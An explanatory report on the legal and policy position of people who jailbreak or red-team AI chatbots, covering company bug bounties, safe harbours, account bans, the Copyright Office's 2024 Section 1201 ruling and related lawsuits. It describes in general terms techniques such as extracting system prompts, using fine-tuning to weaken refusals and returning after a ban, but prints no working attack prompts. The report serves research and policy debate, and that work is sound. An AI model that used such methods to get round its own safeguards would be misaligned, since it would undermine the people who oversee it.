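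Anthropic promises security researchers that it will not pursue legal action over research that, in its "sole determination", was a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Anthropic keeps the final say, as it did in early 2024, though it says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its guidelines. The promise covers only legal action, so Anthropic could still close a researcher's account.

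Security researchers also get better terms on publication than jailbreakers do. Anthropic supports their right to disclose flaws and asks only to coordinate the timing. But researchers have to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation, which has no deadline.

Researchers in Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program or its verification programmes would still need separate authorisation to attack Claude's safeguards.

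### Google rewards other flaws

The exception for testing programmes in Google's general terms gives most jailbreakers little protection, because Google has excluded jailbreaks from its AI bounty since it began paying for flaws in generative AI in October 2023.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its harm is hard to assess. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. And a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so it may be impossible to fix them all.

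These are good reasons not to pay for each jailbreak, but they do little to justify prohibiting the research. Google could permit testing and reporting without paying for it, as OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules seem to do. Google's terms make permission depend on its programmes, so excluding jailbreaks from the bounty also leaves them prohibited.

Google said it planned to give specific researchers grants to study flaws its bounty doesn't cover, including jailbreaks. Grant holders would presumably count as part of a testing programme, but Google would choose who received the grants.

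In October 2025 Google moved these rewards into a dedicated AI programme, which still excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and problems with a model's alignment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The Effective Altruism Forum post, however, lists harmful actions caused by prompt injection among the things Google rewards. Google probably pays when an injection harms someone else, such as by sending their emails to an attacker, but not for showing that an injection is possible. With bonuses, a single report can earn $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

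Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the bounty's first year. About one in six led a product team to fix something, similar to the rate across Google's other bounties. It paid just over $50,000 for AI flaws in that year, and by October 2025 the total had passed $430,000.

Google doesn't try to control what researchers disclose. It asks for reasonable notice and pays only if researchers give it time to fix the flaw, but says "we buy bugs, not silence". This compares well with Anthropic's jailbreak programme, which bars testers from discussing even flaws that no longer exist.

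In the same review, Google explained how its bounty relates to the exceptions in its usage policy for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. It said these exceptions let journalists, academics and security researchers report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons in its products. Google therefore seems to expect academics to find such flaws without joining a programme, which would help a researcher appealing against a restriction. But it didn't say how much testing academics may do to find them. Google also referred to its existing norms of working with researchers in good faith, which offers some reassurance but is weaker than a promise not to sue or suspend them.

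### Meta requires a security bug

Meta lists its Meta AI assistant among the many products its bug bounty covers. Researchers must report a security bug, which Meta describes as a vulnerability in its services or infrastructure that creates a security or privacy risk. Getting the assistant to reveal another user's messages would clearly create such a risk, but getting it to recommend a dangerous dose of medicine would not obviously do so.

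Some attacks on models fall between these examples, such as extracting training data, which Meta's legal protection already covered in early 2024. *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) later announced a fuller scope for reports on generative AI. Meta received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid more than $2.3 million, but those totals cover everything from Facebook to virtual reality headsets, so they don't show how many AI reports it accepted.

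Meta's bounty terms authorise people to test the security of in-scope products, including for the purposes of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main law that researchers worried about in 2024. Further protection depends on whether Meta decides, in its "sole discretion", that the researcher "complied in all respects" with the terms. Read literally, this is stricter than Anthropic's test, because a researcher can act in good faith and still get a detail wrong. Authorisation under the Act also doesn't commit Meta to keeping a researcher's account open.

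### Should companies choose their testers?

Approved-access programmes make the most sense for testing related to biological weapons, where it may be too late to tell testers from abusers afterwards. They also let a company keep a working jailbreak secret while it looks for a fix.

Approved testers can also run better tests than outsiders. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. The institute could also read the reasoning of the models OpenAI uses to monitor safety. With this access, it could examine the safeguards one at a time, whereas an outsider who jailbreaks ChatGPT learns only that some prompt got past all of them together. OpenAI also switched off some enforcement during the tests, which achieves much of what the technical safe harbour was meant to do.

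But companies that choose who tests their models also choose what is tested, and the questions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent jailbreak programmes are about biology. Neither programme is designed to measure how often a chatbot gives bad advice to a suicidal teenager, although far more people will have that conversation than will try to build a weapon.

Selection can also exclude capable people. The Effective Altruism Forum post notes that OpenAI limited an earlier biology bounty to researchers with experience in AI red-teaming, security or biosecurity, and that Anthropic's programme also requires relevant experience. The post suggests a test environment where newcomers could show their ability. This would open the programmes to talented amateurs, and the companies would still know who they were.

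None of the four companies appears to publish how many people apply to its private programmes or how many it accepts, so it is hard to know whether they favour friendly testers. In January 2026, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* described OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping a "tighter grip" on outside research. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment. All four could publish the number of applications, acceptances and rejections with little effort and without revealing anything dangerous.

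In their 2025 policy brief, Klyman and colleagues found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and warned against letting AI companies "grade their own homework". Approved programmes only partly address that concern, because outsiders run the tests but the company decides what they test and, under a non-disclosure agreement, whether the results become public.

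Even the danger of biological weapons doesn't explain why a tester isn't allowed to publish a failure rate with no other details. The public could learn from that rate how well a safeguard works without attackers learning how to defeat it.

### Has anyone adopted HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research?

A company can adopt HackerOne's standard promise for AI research as an alternative to these private programmes. The company then recognises good-faith AI research as authorised and agrees not to sue the researcher (HackerOne, 2026). It also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls.

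This closely resembles the legal safe harbour proposed in March 2024, and HackerOne cites the June 2024 article by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre as one of its influences. HackerOne says a company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively or decide by itself whether someone acted in good faith. Its list of commitments doesn't include keeping accounts open, although an exemption from the terms of service would remove the most obvious reason for closing one.

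HackerOne's older safe harbour, which covers conventional security research, is on by default in new programmes. Companies have to opt in to the AI version, and no public record shows that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta has done so.

Anthropic is the most likely of the four to adopt the AI safe harbour, because it already runs both of its bounties on HackerOne. The AI safe harbour field is empty in HackerOne's May 2026 record of Anthropic's security bounty, and also in the record of an older disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed to new reports that month. The empty fields suggest that Anthropic hasn't adopted the safe harbour, since adopters get a badge to display and a company would have little reason to adopt it quietly. They don't prove that Anthropic considered it and rejected it.

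The older programme also shows the risk of relying on the badge. HackerOne's record lists the conventional safe harbour as enabled, but Anthropic's own text reserved "sole discretion" to judge good faith, contrary to HackerOne's guidance. A researcher would have had to work out which statement applied. She would face a similar problem if Anthropic adopted the AI version but still excluded jailbreaks from its bounty, because adoption doesn't change a programme's scope.

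OpenAI hosts its bounties on Bugcrowd, while Google and Meta use their own sites. All three could still copy HackerOne's commitments into their rules, and OpenAI's rules already include some of them.

### What does the EU code promise external evaluators?

The European Union has asked companies to bring in outside testers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code's safety and security chapter, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies to the most advanced models. Its drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and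 Meta declined.

*European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final code requires signatories to have independent external evaluations, although there was talk of dropping the requirement during drafting. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. A company doesn't need an external evaluator if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint anyone suitably qualified. The second exemption could become a loophole if companies set the qualifications very high.

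The chapter's measure on monitoring models after release also commits signatories not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent external evaluators who test responsibly and follow the company's disclosure procedure. This appears to protect evaluators from both lawsuits and suspensions, which would be a broader promise than OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules or Anthropic's disclosure policy clearly makes.

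It would still protect only evaluators whom a company has given access for this purpose. The doctoral student wouldn't qualify by opening a ChatGPT account and testing carefully. Because the code is concerned with systemic risks, which are specific to the most capable models, a company could also meet its obligations without commissioning a study like the paediatrician's 50 questions about medicine doses.

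## Have researchers been banned, threatened or sued for testing models?

OpenAI has warned people for probing its models, and a doctoral researcher has described losing an account over work that OpenAI staff later cleared. In 2024, advocates for researchers presented US copyright officials with no case of an AI company threatening a tester under copyright law, though such a case would have helped their argument. Testers appear far more likely to lose an account than to be sued, though some methods carry more legal risk than others.

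### The o1 warnings

When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, it hid the models' full reasoning and showed users a summary written by a second model. It soon warned some users who asked about the hidden reasoning.

Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, reports that OpenAI emailed users and accused them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards". (Strawberry was OpenAI's code name for the model.) OpenAI told them to stop and warned that they could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", presumably o1, if they committed further violations. It was therefore threatening to withdraw particular models, not to close the whole account.

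The people who got warnings had been doing different things. A pseudonymous user called thebes reported getting one for using the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, got one after telling the model *not* to say anything about its reasoning trace, according to PC Gamer. That request was the opposite of what OpenAI was trying to prevent. 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* also names Marco Figueroa, who managed a generative AI bug bounty at Mozilla and said the email had followed a series of jailbreaks. Of the three, only Figueroa was clearly red-teaming.

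Landymore notes that users disagreed about the trigger, and that some thought the single word "reasoning" was enough. Goodside's case suggests that the filter reacted to certain words whatever the user wanted. But users inferred the trigger from the warnings they received, and people whose prompts went through had no reason to post. Landymore and PC Gamer rely on those users' posts, so they give only one side. Neither says that anyone lost access.

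OpenAI said it hides the model's reasoning so that its developers can read it unfiltered, including anything that breaks safety rules. If it showed the reasoning to users, it would have to clean it up first. It also acknowledged that hiding the reasoning gives it a competitive advantage. Neither reason justifies warning someone for a prompt that didn't ask for the reasoning.

The warnings are a useful test of OpenAI's research exception, which was probably in force that month. Figueroa could have argued that the jailbreaks were research under the publication policy, but only after the email arrived.

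### Locked out by mistake

In a more serious case, a doctoral candidate who studies language model security reported that OpenAI's automated system flagged their prompts as cyber abuse and deactivated their account, cutting off past conversations, the API and prepaid credits. The system also labeled the decision final almost immediately. Some hours later, the candidate managed to reach a human specialist, who reviewed the research logs and cleared the work.

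This is only the candidate's version, and it isn't clear whether or when OpenAI restored the account. If that version is accurate, OpenAI's reviewer recognised the research as legitimate within hours, well within the 30 days that Longpre and colleagues had suggested for an appeal. But the experiment had already stopped, and the candidate had to find a way around a process that OpenAI's system had marked as closed.

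The details of these cases are public because the people involved posted them, but the details of most of the suspensions that Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 are not. Cases involving OpenAI are easier to find than cases involving Anthropic, Google or Meta, partly because ChatGPT has an enormous number of users and some of those who got the o1 warnings were well known on social media. This doesn't mean that OpenAI is the strictest of the four.

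Public complaints are also a poor sample because a fraudster who loses an account can claim to be a researcher, and a real researcher may keep quiet in the hope of winning an appeal. The companies could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing how many accounts they suspend for circumvention and how many they restore.

### Studies that nobody punished

Many researchers have broken the companies' safeguards and published the results with no apparent adverse consequences, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a report on proposed exemptions from copyright law. One study it cites tried adversarial prompts on ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Another tested 13 forbidden scenarios taken from OpenAI's usage policy, and a third used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to see whether further training weakened a model's safeguards.

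Researchers have kept publishing this kind of work under their own names. In November 2025, for example, Icaro Lab, an Italian research group, reported that its hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 62 percent of the time across 25 models, including some from each of the four companies.

These researchers are easy to identify, and they name the models they attacked in their papers, so a company that wanted to close their accounts could do so with little effort. The lack of visible reprisals is therefore good evidence that companies tolerate at least some research that their rules forbid.

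This record is much weaker evidence that the rules do no harm. A student who reads OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing and picks another topic won't appear in any list of studies or suspensions. A company that tolerates research by well-known laboratories may treat someone with no reputation or contacts differently. It can also stop tolerating research at any time without changing its policy.

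Enforcement can affect which chatbots published studies cover. One team in the Copyright Office's record tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without incident, but the Chinese company Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts to jailbreak its chatbot, Ernie. The team left Ernie out of its main study and ran only a small experiment on it, partly because of the suspensions and partly because Ernie was designed for Chinese. A chatbot whose maker bans testers quickly may look safer simply because fewer people publish jailbreaks for it.

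The risk of being banned may also help explain why downloadable models such as Llama are popular with testers, who can run them without an account that a company could close. But these models are also cheap to run and give researchers access to the weights, so some researchers would have chosen them anyway.

A survey could help distinguish between these explanations if it reached people who study AI in general, including those who have never published a jailbreak. It would need to cover which projects they had dropped or moved to another model, and why. It should also include separate questions about lawsuits and lost accounts.

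Better records of what happens after a researcher reports a flaw would also help. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and other supporters of the March 2024 letter, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broad company disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. A dated report in a standard form would give a researcher some proof of good faith if a company later suspended her. If a central body kept the reports, outsiders could also see how companies responded to them.

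### What could a company sue for?

A company that wanted to sue a tester in the United States would most likely consider claims for breach of contract, unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and circumvention under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The strength of each claim depends on what the tester did.

| What the tester does | Breach of contract | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Section 1201 |
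|---|---|---|---|
| Sends jailbreak prompts from her own account | Usually | Unlikely, but unsettled | Unlikely, according to the Copyright Office |
| Opens another account after a ban | Usually | A real risk | Unlikely, according to the Copyright Office |
| Tricks a model into revealing its hidden instructions | Usually | Unlikely, but unsettled | Disputed between two government agencies |
| Breaks into a log-in system | Yes | A clear risk | A real risk |

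#### Breach of contract

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. The doctoral student with 2,000 adversarial prompts agreed to OpenAI's consumer terms, which forbid bypassing safety mitigations, and she bypassed them in 140 successful jailbreaks. She could cite the promise in OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules, but her defence would be weaker against a company that had made no such promise.

The company would gain little from winning, however, because courts normally award damages for a loss, and a paying subscriber who sends 2,000 prompts hasn't cost it much. A lawsuit would also draw attention to her results. Closing her account costs the company almost nothing, which probably explains much of why bans are more common than lawsuits.

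#### The anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more frightening because it carries criminal as well as civil penalties. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

That helps the student, because OpenAI lets her type prompts into ChatGPT, and a jailbreak is a prompt typed into the same box for a purpose OpenAI forbids. OpenAI could reply that a safeguard is a barrier and that the answers behind it are off limits. The student has the better argument, but she could still lose, because the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can. In a civil case, OpenAI would also usually have to show that it lost at least $5,000 within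 a year.

A researcher would face more legal risk if OpenAI banned her and she came back under another account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A ban is much the same as being told to stop. Reid Southen, who opened new accounts after Midjourney banned him, may therefore have taken a bigger legal risk by returning than by initially testing the image generator.

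The Justice Department's 2022 policy protects good-faith security research and also directs federal prosecutors not to bring a case merely because someone broke the terms of service of a website open to the public. The second provision may be more useful to a jailbreaker, since it applies whether or not a chatbot's bad advice counts as a security flaw. But the policy is guidance that the department can change, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing.

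#### The petition on copyright law

In a civil case under Section 1201, a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of the student's 140 successful jailbreaks counted as an act of circumvention, she could owe between $28,000 and $350,000, even if the company proved no loss. These damages depend on whether a jailbreak is circumvention at all.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one so that researchers could study bias in generative models. It was among seven classes of new exemptions under consideration, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, and a group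 of academics then asked the Office to widen the proposed exemption to cover research into AI "trustworthiness", including discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful output.

The transcript in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) lists Longpre among the nine panellists who discussed the proposal on 17 April 2024, six weeks after the letter. Opponents included the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which worried that a broad exemption might extend to disc players. Steven Englund, who appeared for a group of copyright owners, said that if fear of breaking a company's terms was stopping projects, an exemption would make no difference, because the Office could not protect anyone from a contract claim.

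The Librarian rejected the petition that October, and the final rule in the Federal Register (2024) took effect on the 28th. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgement on the value of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

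### Why the Copyright Office said no

The Register gave two main reasons for recommending a refusal. The first was that the companies, not Section 1201, were stopping the research, because they ran the models on their own servers and could close accounts, limit use or change a model in the middle of a study. An exemption from copyright law would leave those powers in place.

The Register cited the researchers' own paper as evidence that the law was not the main obstacle. In it, Longpre and colleagues had written that a legal safe harbour doesn't prevent account suspensions. She was right that an exemption would not have saved anyone's account. But the academics had also told her that legal risk made the fear of suspension worse, and legal risk can be a real obstacle even if suspensions are an important one too.

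The Register's second reason, which helps researchers more, is that a chatbot's safeguards probably aren't the kind of measure Section 1201 protects. The section covers measures that require something from the user, such as a password, before they give access to a work. Chatbot safeguards include filters, hidden instructions and training that teaches a model to refuse, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts can get through them without any password or key.

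She doubted that a jailbreak would circumvent safeguards even if they did control access. The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, and there was no evidence in the record that the user had disabled or removed anything. The consequences come from how the company interprets its terms. She reached a similar conclusion about researchers who fine-tune a hosted model and weaken its refusals, partly because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken them by accident.

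The Register also dealt with two practical problems that testers face:

- Most district courts have held that using valid log-in details without permission is not circumvention, so opening another account after a ban probably doesn't violate Section 1201. She added that she wasn't approving of the practice.
- Limits on how many prompts a user may send don't control access to a copyrighted work either. OpenAI's own documentation explains how to space out requests to stay within its limits.

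If Section 1201 did apply, she thought all four fair use factors would favour the researchers. She also suggested that an exemption could backfire by implying that any research outside it was illegal.

#### How good was the evidence?

The Register found no convincing example of Section 1201 deterring research. The Baidu suspensions had restricted a study, but the researchers didn't say they would have bypassed them if the law had allowed it. Southen had opened two more accounts and finished the project, and nothing in the record indicated that Midjourney had threatened a Section 1201 claim. The academics described a general chilling effect but didn't identify a project that anyone had abandoned because of the law.

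This is useful evidence because the petitioners had to prove their case and included people who knew the field well. If they had known of a threatening letter under Section 1201, they would probably have mentioned it. But the method favours cases that researchers can document. Southen's persistence counted against the petition, and a researcher who gave up after the first ban might never have written about it. The Register said that advocates didn't necessarily need a threatened lawsuit to show a chilling effect, but she gave the lack of examples more weight because she already doubted that such a lawsuit could succeed.

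#### The disagreement over hidden instructions

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that the Copyright Office must consult, wanted the exemption. NTIA thinks copyright law should not hinder AI trustworthiness research. It agreed with the Register about new accounts and limits on use, but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak.

Companies often give a model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that guide its answers. NTIA thought that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to obtain instructions the model was trained not to reveal has circumvented a technical measure. The Register of Copyrights disagreed, at least on the evidence she had.

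NTIA's view is easier to defend for jailbreaks that extract system prompts than for most others. A long system prompt written by a company's staff may qualify for copyright, and the jailbreak gives the user a copy of it. When the student's jailbreak produces dangerous medical advice, she hasn't obtained an existing work the company was withholding.

Models such as o1 produce reasoning that companies hide from users, as they do system prompts. Because the model writes this reasoning and US copyright generally requires a human author, a researcher who extracted it would probably have a better defence under Section 1201 than one who extracted a system prompt. She would still break OpenAI's current usage policy if she circumvented safeguards to do it.

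NTIA also thought that Section 1201 still mattered despite a ban in a company's terms, because breaking a contract may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201. That is a fair answer to Englund, since a researcher may accept the risk of losing an account and paying small damages, but not the risk of owing hundreds of thousands of dollars.

#### What is the ruling worth?

Advocates for researchers treated the refusal as a partial success. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the reasoning "good news" because the Office had said that common research techniques don't by themselves violate Section 1201. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Cohen, wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling had reduced researchers' legal risk. Both organisations had an interest in presenting it this way, since HackerOne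 took part in the proceeding and the Center set up the Hacking Policy Council.

The Register of Copyrights' reasoning still helps researchers. A researcher accused of circumvention could point out that she considered jailbreaks in detail and thought the ban on circumvention probably didn't apply. An exemption would have been safer, because she said only that a violation was unlikely, based on a thin record, and a court could disagree. Her reasoning also doesn't affect claims under a contract or the anti-hacking law.

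NTIA had asked her to reduce the uncertainty by interpreting an existing exemption for security research to cover some AI research, but she declined. That exemption applies to devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, or to computers whose owner has agreed to the test, so it would not have helped someone testing ChatGPT without OpenAI's permission.

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the first comments on ten classes of proposals. AI researchers might not win an exemption in a later round even with better evidence of deterrence. The Register said in 2024 that she would have significant reservations about authorising research on other people's servers, partly because the company running them has to pay for the computing.

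### Who has faced a lawsuit?

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over the use of its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft accused them of using stolen customer credentials to enter the service, bypassing its safeguards to produce harmful images, and selling others the ability to do the same. Its claims included violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

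The allegations against these defendants describe a criminal business rather than careless research. The stolen credentials give Microsoft a much stronger hacking claim than it would have against a subscriber who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account. The copyright claim is less straightforward, because the rulings the Register relied on suggest that using someone else's valid password may not be circumvention.

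OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking ChatGPT while asking a court to dismiss parts of the newspaper's lawsuit against it, so this is not an example of a company suing a tester either. The Register considered the accusation too vague to show that Section 1201 deterred research.

By October 2024, the Copyright Office had seen no concrete example of an AI company using Section 1201 against a good-faith researcher. Its record doesn't cover the two years since, and a company can settle a dispute privately or send a letter that the recipient never publishes. A lawsuit against a researcher seems unlikely but is still possible.

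### When the pressure comes from the government

In June 2026, the US government publicly attacked a security researcher who had helped to assess a possible flaw in a model. Amazon had raised concerns about the security of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and people familiar with the concerns said they centred on a jailbreak. Anthropic brought in the researcher to assess them. The researcher was an expert on undiscovered software flaws and had helped the Defense Department set up its bug bounty.

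The Trump administration, which was in a dispute with Anthropic, then portrayed the expert as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a security specialist who had spoken to technical staff involved, said the problems Amazon found did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. Axios reported that the dispute had raised the broader question of whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research.

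The researcher had Anthropic's permission, and so had no reason to fear a ban or lawsuit from the company. Even the safe harbour proposed in March 2024 would have offered little protection, because it would bind only companies.
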